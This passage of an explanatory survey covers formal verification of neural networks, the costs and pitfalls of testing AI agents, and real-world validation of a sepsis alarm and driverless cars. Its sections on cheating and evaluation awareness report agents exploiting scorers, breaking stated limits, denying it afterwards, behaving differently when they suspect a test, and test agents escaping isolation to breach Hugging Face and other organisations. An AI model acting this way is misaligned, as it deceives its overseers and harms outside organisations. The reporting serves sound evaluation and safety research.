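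The sets of inputs that a proof covers can be very small. In one competition benchmark, MetaRoom, a camera moves or turns indoors, with example movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems, but a camera on a moving car shakes far more than the one in these examples.

Some researchers try to make proofs cover more real-world conditions by attaching a second network that generates the images. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, this generator produces a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a recognition network estimates the distance correctly across a small range of scenes. The winning verifier settled 20 of 21 such problems. A proof covers every scene the generator can produce in that range, but it doesn't apply to scenes with reflective strips if the generator never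 renders the strips properly.

In language tasks, there is a further gap between the inputs a verifier checks and real sentences. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. Researchers draw a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, and the verifier checks whether a claim holds at every point in the box. The winning verifier refuted 662 of the 1,080 claims. However, a counterexample may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, so a proof may miss a real failure.

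Even the guarantees from the ACAS Xu proofs depend on the rest of the aircraft. A network may be proven never to report "clear of conflict" when its inputs show an intruder close ahead, but if the sensor gives the wrong distance, the network could still report it when an intruder is close.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

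Operators of critical infrastructure must meet high safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. They turn to mathematical proof because testing can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates, and they argue that systems with proven safety guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them.

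In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson criticizes the world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a verifier would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. Engineers have known of these limits for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks one kind of proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who did only this would lose to those building generally capable AI.

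The disagreement is about how much of the world a useful proof must describe. A model can leave out most of the details if it makes cautious assumptions about them. To prove that a coding agent cannot reach a customer's database, an engineer needs a model of the network connections and access permissions, which people designed and can state exactly. The engineer still has to assume that the hardware works and that nobody gives the agent a password. To prove that the agent's advice never harms anyone, the engineer would need a model of the people who read it. Dickson's objection is very strong against the second proof and much weaker against the first.

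The largest public test of the idea has moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed, in early 2024, to demonstrate the economic value of frontier AI in business- and safety-critical domains. In June 2025, ARIA sought a single team to develop the machine learning for this, with a budget that DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists as £18 million. It stopped the selection that November, explaining that general progress in AI would probably supply many of the needed capabilities anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team (ARIA, 2025).

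ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and, in May 2026, adopted a new thesis centred on tools for proof and their use in cybersecurity. It has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics. Still, the new projects mostly concern systems with exact descriptions, and they will not show whether anyone can build an adequate model of a hospital or a city street.

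### Proving the output instead of the model

Engineers who can't prove anything useful about a language model may still be able to prove that a particular piece of its work is correct. If the model writes a formal proof, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step, will reject the proof if it is invalid. This holds even if the model is unreliable or malicious, so the user only has to trust the proof assistant and the statement of what was proved.

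For the coding agent that must repair the export of old records, part of the statement might be

$$\text{read}(\text{write}(d)) = d \quad \text{for every valid date } d ,$$

meaning that a date survives being written to a file and read back. A test suite tries some dates, perhaps a few hundred, while a proof covers them all. An agent that had added a special exception for the one date in the tests could not prove this.

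The statement being proved can still be wrong. If the agent's code writes the year 1957 as 7591 and reverses the digits back when reading, the proof succeeds, but a customer who opens the file in another program sees the wrong year. The proof also succeeds if somebody defines a "valid" year as 1970 or later, but the original fault remains. A correct proof about the code also doesn't show that the agent stayed within its task while writing the code.

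Mathematics suits this approach because people often care about the statement itself. Epoch AI's open problems in Lean, described earlier, are an example. By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved.

ARIA says it set up its programme because AI agents now write code far faster than people can, and the ability to check that code has not kept up. One example is Vibecheck, an entrant in the verification competition that its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded wrong answers in the regular track. That is good test evidence, but nobody has reported a proof that Vibecheck itself is correct.

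## Running tests on capable models

Most of a coding agent's work can't be specified precisely enough to prove it correct, so testers have to run the agent and look at what it does. This takes much more than scoring a detector on a folder of photographs, because the agent needs an environment to work in, may run for days, and can act on anything it can reach.

### What a run needs

Suppose an outside tester wants to know whether a new model, working as a coding agent, can fix the export of records from before 1970. The developer usually keeps the model on its own computers and gives the tester an endpoint, a network address that accepts text and returns the model's reply. The tester supplies the tools for reading and running code, a sandbox with a copy of the project, and a scorer that decides whether the fix works. Because a score doesn't show how the agent got its result, somebody also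 has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote and did.

Epoch AI's test on 68 open mathematics problems shows how much care testing a capable model can take. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how each attempt uses two containers, which are sealed-off software environments, with no network connection. The model works in the first, where it has a command line, a text editor, mathematical software and a display of its remaining time and money. Because it can't search the web, this container also holds the text of 476,000 mathematics papers. The second container holds a clean copy of the proof checker. Only the finished proof passes between them, so nothing the model alters in its own container can affect the verdict. The checker also rejects any proof whose statement differs from Epoch's copy.

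Few agent tests have such a strict scorer, and many are awkward to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes shared software the team built for running nine agent benchmarks. Before that, setting up a single benchmark could take a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more. The new software spreads the tasks over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some companies replace the model behind an endpoint without notice, so two runs a week apart may not test the same model.

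The researchers then used a language model to help them read the transcripts from four of the benchmarks, and found problems that weren't visible in the scores alone. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. One scaffold had leaked test data to the agent. The researchers discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and had to discard that scaffold's results.

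Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts for about \$40,000. A person who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need about 3,600 hours to read them all. At \$150 an hour, that would cost about \$540,000, more than 13 times as much as the runs. Evaluators therefore read a selection or use another model to screen the transcripts first, and accept that they will miss some of what happened.

### Four days to test a model

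Evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one endpoint with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Larger tests also need more computing power, which makes good tests harder to fund.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

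A usage limit can restrict testing as much as a deadline. Epoch AI allows each of its 68 attempts up to 72 hours. The run takes at most three days if the endpoint can serve all of them at once, but up to 21 days if it can serve only ten at a time, because the tester then needs seven batches. An evaluator can write tasks and install software before getting access to the model, but can't adapt the scaffold to it, read its transcripts or repeat a suspicious result until then.

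### What a run costs

At \$300 per problem, Epoch AI's run can cost up to

$$68 \times \$300 = \$20{,}400$$

for one model. In its first round, Epoch tested five. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

Astra's run cost more than this. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch's software used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the attempts that reached the \$300 limit had cost \$545 to \$572 each. The whole run therefore cost about \$36,000 to \$38,000. Epoch corrected the score by counting only solutions that had cost at most \$300 at the true prices.

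Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. It reports that all the attempts together cost more than \$220,000, and that Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and all of these failed. On hard tasks, failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones because the agent works until its budget runs out.

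The average cost of an attempt ranges from less than \$2 to hundreds of dollars, depending on the test. *Video2World* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build interactive simulations from videos. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many benchmarks, including PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 research papers.

| Test | Attempts | Approximate total cost | Average cost per attempt |
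|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, nine models (2025) | 21,730 | \$40,000 | \$1.84 |
| Simulations from video, nine agents (2026) | 1,998 | \$9,700, plus 286 hours on a graphics processor for scoring | \$4.85 |
| PaperBench, one agent | 20 | \$9,500, including scoring | \$475 |
| Open mathematics problems, one model (2026) | 68 | Up to \$20,400 | Up to \$300 |

The totals in the table cover different numbers of models, so the last column is the better comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at roughly \$800, which many university groups could afford. But evaluators need longer and more realistic tasks for the strongest models, and those cost hundreds of dollars per attempt.

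Most of these prices also cover only one attempt per task. Eight attempts each would raise the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's bill from \$40,000 to about \$320,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent's success rate on a customer-service benchmark can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% if it has to succeed on all eight. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, the second figure would be below 2%, since $0.6^8 \approx 0.017$. The agent must therefore be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a company would want to know which before assigning it work.

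Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost \$1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost \$171 and scored 42%. The scores alone wouldn't show a buyer this ninefold difference in price.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the cost of testing. On question-and-answer benchmarks, using a well-chosen sample of questions can cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking the models almost identically. For agents, choosing tasks of medium difficulty cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead trains a program to predict from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. These methods work well for ranking agents but are less suitable for finding rare, dangerous behaviour, because testers can't see what an agent would have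 done in the steps they cut off.

### Low scores and elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. If a tester forgets to let a coding agent run the project's tests, the agent may fail at a repair it could have made. The wording of the task can also hide what a model can do. One benchmark tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes gave no answer even after finding the right information.

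Epoch's mathematics test has a similar ambiguity because it accepts only proofs in Lean, so a model could find a correct argument and still score zero. When an OpenAI model resolved one famous Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. A later translation into Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to rebuild a known result that Lean's library lacked. Astra's budget display was also misleading, and still showed about \$140 remaining when Astra had spent its real \$300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a correct display might have changed how Astra worked.

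The limit on computing is the best-measured cause of low scores. Evaluators usually report what an agent achieves with a fixed amount of computing, as METR (2026) notes in a comparison of ways to measure ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tracked how success rose as it allowed models more tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow cybersecurity tests only after using 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish a longer exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

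Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first and makes the model's time horizon look shorter. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so progress across the past year's models looked about 60% faster with the higher limit.

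More computing doesn't always help. On a healthcare benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher setting for reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. AISI suggests that extra effort is most useful where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code it has written.

A high score achieved without cheating shows that a model can do the tasks, but a low score may only reflect a poor test setup. This matters most when a developer wants to cite the low score as evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous. AISI's remedy is to test at several token budgets and see whether the scores stop rising. If they are still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testing with 20 times as many tokens may cost about 20 times as much, and an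 evaluator with four days may not have time for it.

### High scores and exploited scorers

Agents can also score too high by cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The word describes the agent's behavior and does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

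| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. An agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing four and cheating on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester drops those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length therefore fall within the agent's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success.

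None of the three ways to score attempts in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved the tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out makes the remaining set of tasks easier if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Leaving them out also gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

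METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so a test meant to provide independent evidence depended partly on the developer's figures.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must find hidden text in a simulated computer system while staying within stated limits. Every model AISI examined cheated by breaking the limits in some attempts. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts), according to The Decoder. These are lower bounds, because the language model AISI used to search the transcripts may have missed some cases. The more capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods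 matter as well as ability.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for every capability result it publishes, which slows the work.

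METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, so METR thinks the monitoring would probably catch more serious tendencies too. But METR also warns that if a later model is caught misbehaving less, it may be behaving better or it may have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't distinguish the two.

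### Models that recognise a test

Even a sound scorer measures only what a model does during the test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Drivers slow down when they spot a police car, so an officer who times only that stretch of road will underestimate how fast people drive elsewhere.

Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. They showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the score was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. One question asked whether the conversation seemed to have developed naturally or been planned.

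Both groups measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Needham and colleagues' best result was 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. In Li and colleagues' study, the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored the same company's older models in the study.

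These models still make many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts based on real coding sessions. On average, the models identified a transcript as a test 41% of the time when Claude Opus had written it and 60% when a Gemini model had, although the correct figure was zero in both cases. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A study that takes its real conversations mainly from one company's model can therefore make the judges look better or worse at telling tests from real use than they are.

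Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it considers the question unprompted. Evaluators have looked for unprompted recognition in models' written reasoning and found very different rates. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its users don't share). They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests. All these rates are lower bounds on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

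Recognizing an evaluation does harm only if it changes what a model does, and finding out requires an experiment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a test model that adds a particular marker to some of its answers. Adding a sentence to the instructions that described the situation as an evaluation made the marker more common, while adding one that denied this almost eliminated it. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model in real use can still be under evaluation. The experiment shows that behaviour can depend heavily on this cue, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

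Anthropic tried something similar on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test and then repeating its behavioural tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result from Anthropic's published report on the model (its system card). The altered model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed. Anthropic suggests that the ordinary tests may make the model look safer than it is in real use, or that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would also protect real users. thezvi adds that the intervention reduced the model's remarks about being tested but had less effect on unspoken recognition, so the full effect could be larger.

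Anthropic reports "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in the later Claude Opus 4.8, with apparently only modest effects on behaviour. This is some evidence against the worst fears, though it comes from the model's developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam was more pessimistic. In an open statement quoted by NPR, he warned that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

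*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Li and colleagues point out that the bias can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. That is dangerous when the test is connected to the real world.

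### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably caused it. METR published an independent investigation in August. The test's designers had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Exploiting a scorer usually ruins only a measurement, but in this case it harmed another company.

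OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had already disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations since April during wrongly configured tests. A month later, Anthropic wrote that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. NPR reports that both companies have since said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

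In the same month, from 25 to 28 July, agents in two cybersecurity challenges run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. The actions were unsuccessful, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI says it deliberately gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests to measure what the models could do without them. AISI discovered the problem when its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the testing systems.

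The failures had different causes: OpenAI's agents got past barriers that should have isolated them, while Anthropic's tests had configuration errors. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so its test depended partly on the agents staying within the permitted targets. AISI's study of cheating had already found that models sometimes ignore such limits. In one earlier test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems through an outside service. Those systems were secure enough to prevent a breach, and AISI has since strengthened them.

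Testers used to treat a model's release as the first point at which it could do harm. After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring would all help, but that none of them solves the problem of containing something much smarter than the people who built the container.

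Testers can remove the internet connection from some tests with little loss, as Epoch AI did when it gave models a stored library of papers. The connection is harder to replace when testing whether an agent could attack a live network. A simulated network protects outsiders, but it may lack defences or weaknesses that real networks have, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

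## Checking the system in real use and after each change

Suppose the pedestrian detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 90% by night. In the test set, 5% of the pedestrians appear in night scenes, so the detector misses

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.45\% .$$

A taxi company then runs the car mainly in the evening, and 40% of the pedestrians it meets are out at night. The detector now misses

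$$0.60 \times 1\% + 0.40 \times 10\% = 4.6\% .$$

Nobody altered the detector or miscounted a result. Distribution shift alone more than tripled the misses.

If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and a fraction $q$ of pedestrians appear at night, its overall miss rate is $1\% + 9\% \times q$. A company that can tolerate 2% should therefore use this detector only where $q$ is below about 11%. It can work this out before buying a car if the supplier publishes separate results for day and night. But the calculation assumes that the night miss rate is still 10%. If the city gives its road workers a new kind of reflective jacket, that figure may be out of date, and reweighting the old results would not reveal the change, so somebody has to check the system where people use it.

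### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills unless doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Researchers used the same measure for models recognising tests, and guessing scores 0.5 on it.

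Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and found an AUROC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A later meta-analysis pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't predict from Epic's figures, or even from another hospital's, how well the model would work on its own patients.

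Part of the gap came from a disagreement over what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a model that uses those orders can score well on old records while giving doctors little new information.

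In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to predict.

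| Health system | AUROC | Risk score that triggers the alarm | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. But most alarms were still false, and the same threshold caught different shares of cases at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases. The target of catching 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught only about 42% of the total.

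The study measured how well the alarms predicted sepsis, not whether they saved lives. An alarm that prompted early treatment could prevent the sepsis and so be counted as false. Sepsis was about as common as before in the four systems, so this probably didn't happen often.

Wong, Otles and colleagues did not publish their outside evaluation of the first version until three years after Epic released it. The first outside study of the second version across several health systems came about four years after that version's release. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

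### Trials of people working with language models

Unlike a benchmark, a randomised trial includes the people who use the model. Researchers choose at random who may use it, or for which tasks.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They note that leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Seventy-seven could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results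 didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. At growing cells, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which a beginner may not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

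This is weak evidence that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. It is also a poor guide to the worst case, because the participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The models were soon out of date. The trial began in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2.

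*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that is closer to the case of the coding agent. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A company that had only asked its programmers would have concluded that the tools were saving time.

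Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down other programmers or that it would keep slowing down the ones they studied. The same tools might help beginners a lot when they work on unfamiliar code. The developers in the study mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and by the time the paper appeared in July, the laboratory novices were already using Anthropic's next generation of models.

METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, and that interval also included no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay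 from \$150 an hour to \$50.

Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures only about 17%. The more useful the tools become, the harder it is to find people who will work without them for a trial. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. A survey is easier to run, and in May METR (2026) reported that people's median estimate of their own speed-up was three times. But the original trial is a good reason to doubt such estimates, and METR's own staff, who knew about it, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

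### Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to compare them with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver. It is the latest study on Waymo's list of peer-reviewed comparisons. The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding motorways. The researchers gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most and adjusted for the third of injury crashes that people don't report. According to Human Progress, Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

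Waymo's *Safety Impact* has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. The 95% reduction implies about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The peer-reviewed studies came from Waymo, as TechSpot points out, so an outside comparison is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, the insurers' research body, provides one using a different method. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes by their automated cars, but people report only some of their crashes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive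 gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

Luck can't explain that gap, because human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. Misjudging which crashes to count is a more serious source of error, but to erase the difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard about 139 Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they kept. They also found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

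The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles. The two Austin figures cover different kinds of crash, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the larger sample.

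One objection to these comparisons is that the human group includes drunk and tired drivers, and people in old cars. Insurance data help address the concern about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo also can't use the data to adjust for time of day, although crashes are generally more common late at night.

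Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few to compare death rates reliably.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' cars. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that, per mile driven in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers and Cruise's crashed much more often. Cruise's programme shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

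Companies that operate self-driving vehicles must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can cover every company but can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues warn that nobody can keep reading every crash description by hand as the fleets grow.

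### Releasing and retesting updates

Waymo's crash record covers more than one version of its software. Before each release, Waymo tests the new version and uses a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. It treats the crash record as a later check on that process. A good record over 271 million miles is therefore evidence that Waymo's approval process works, but only indirect evidence that next month's version is safe.

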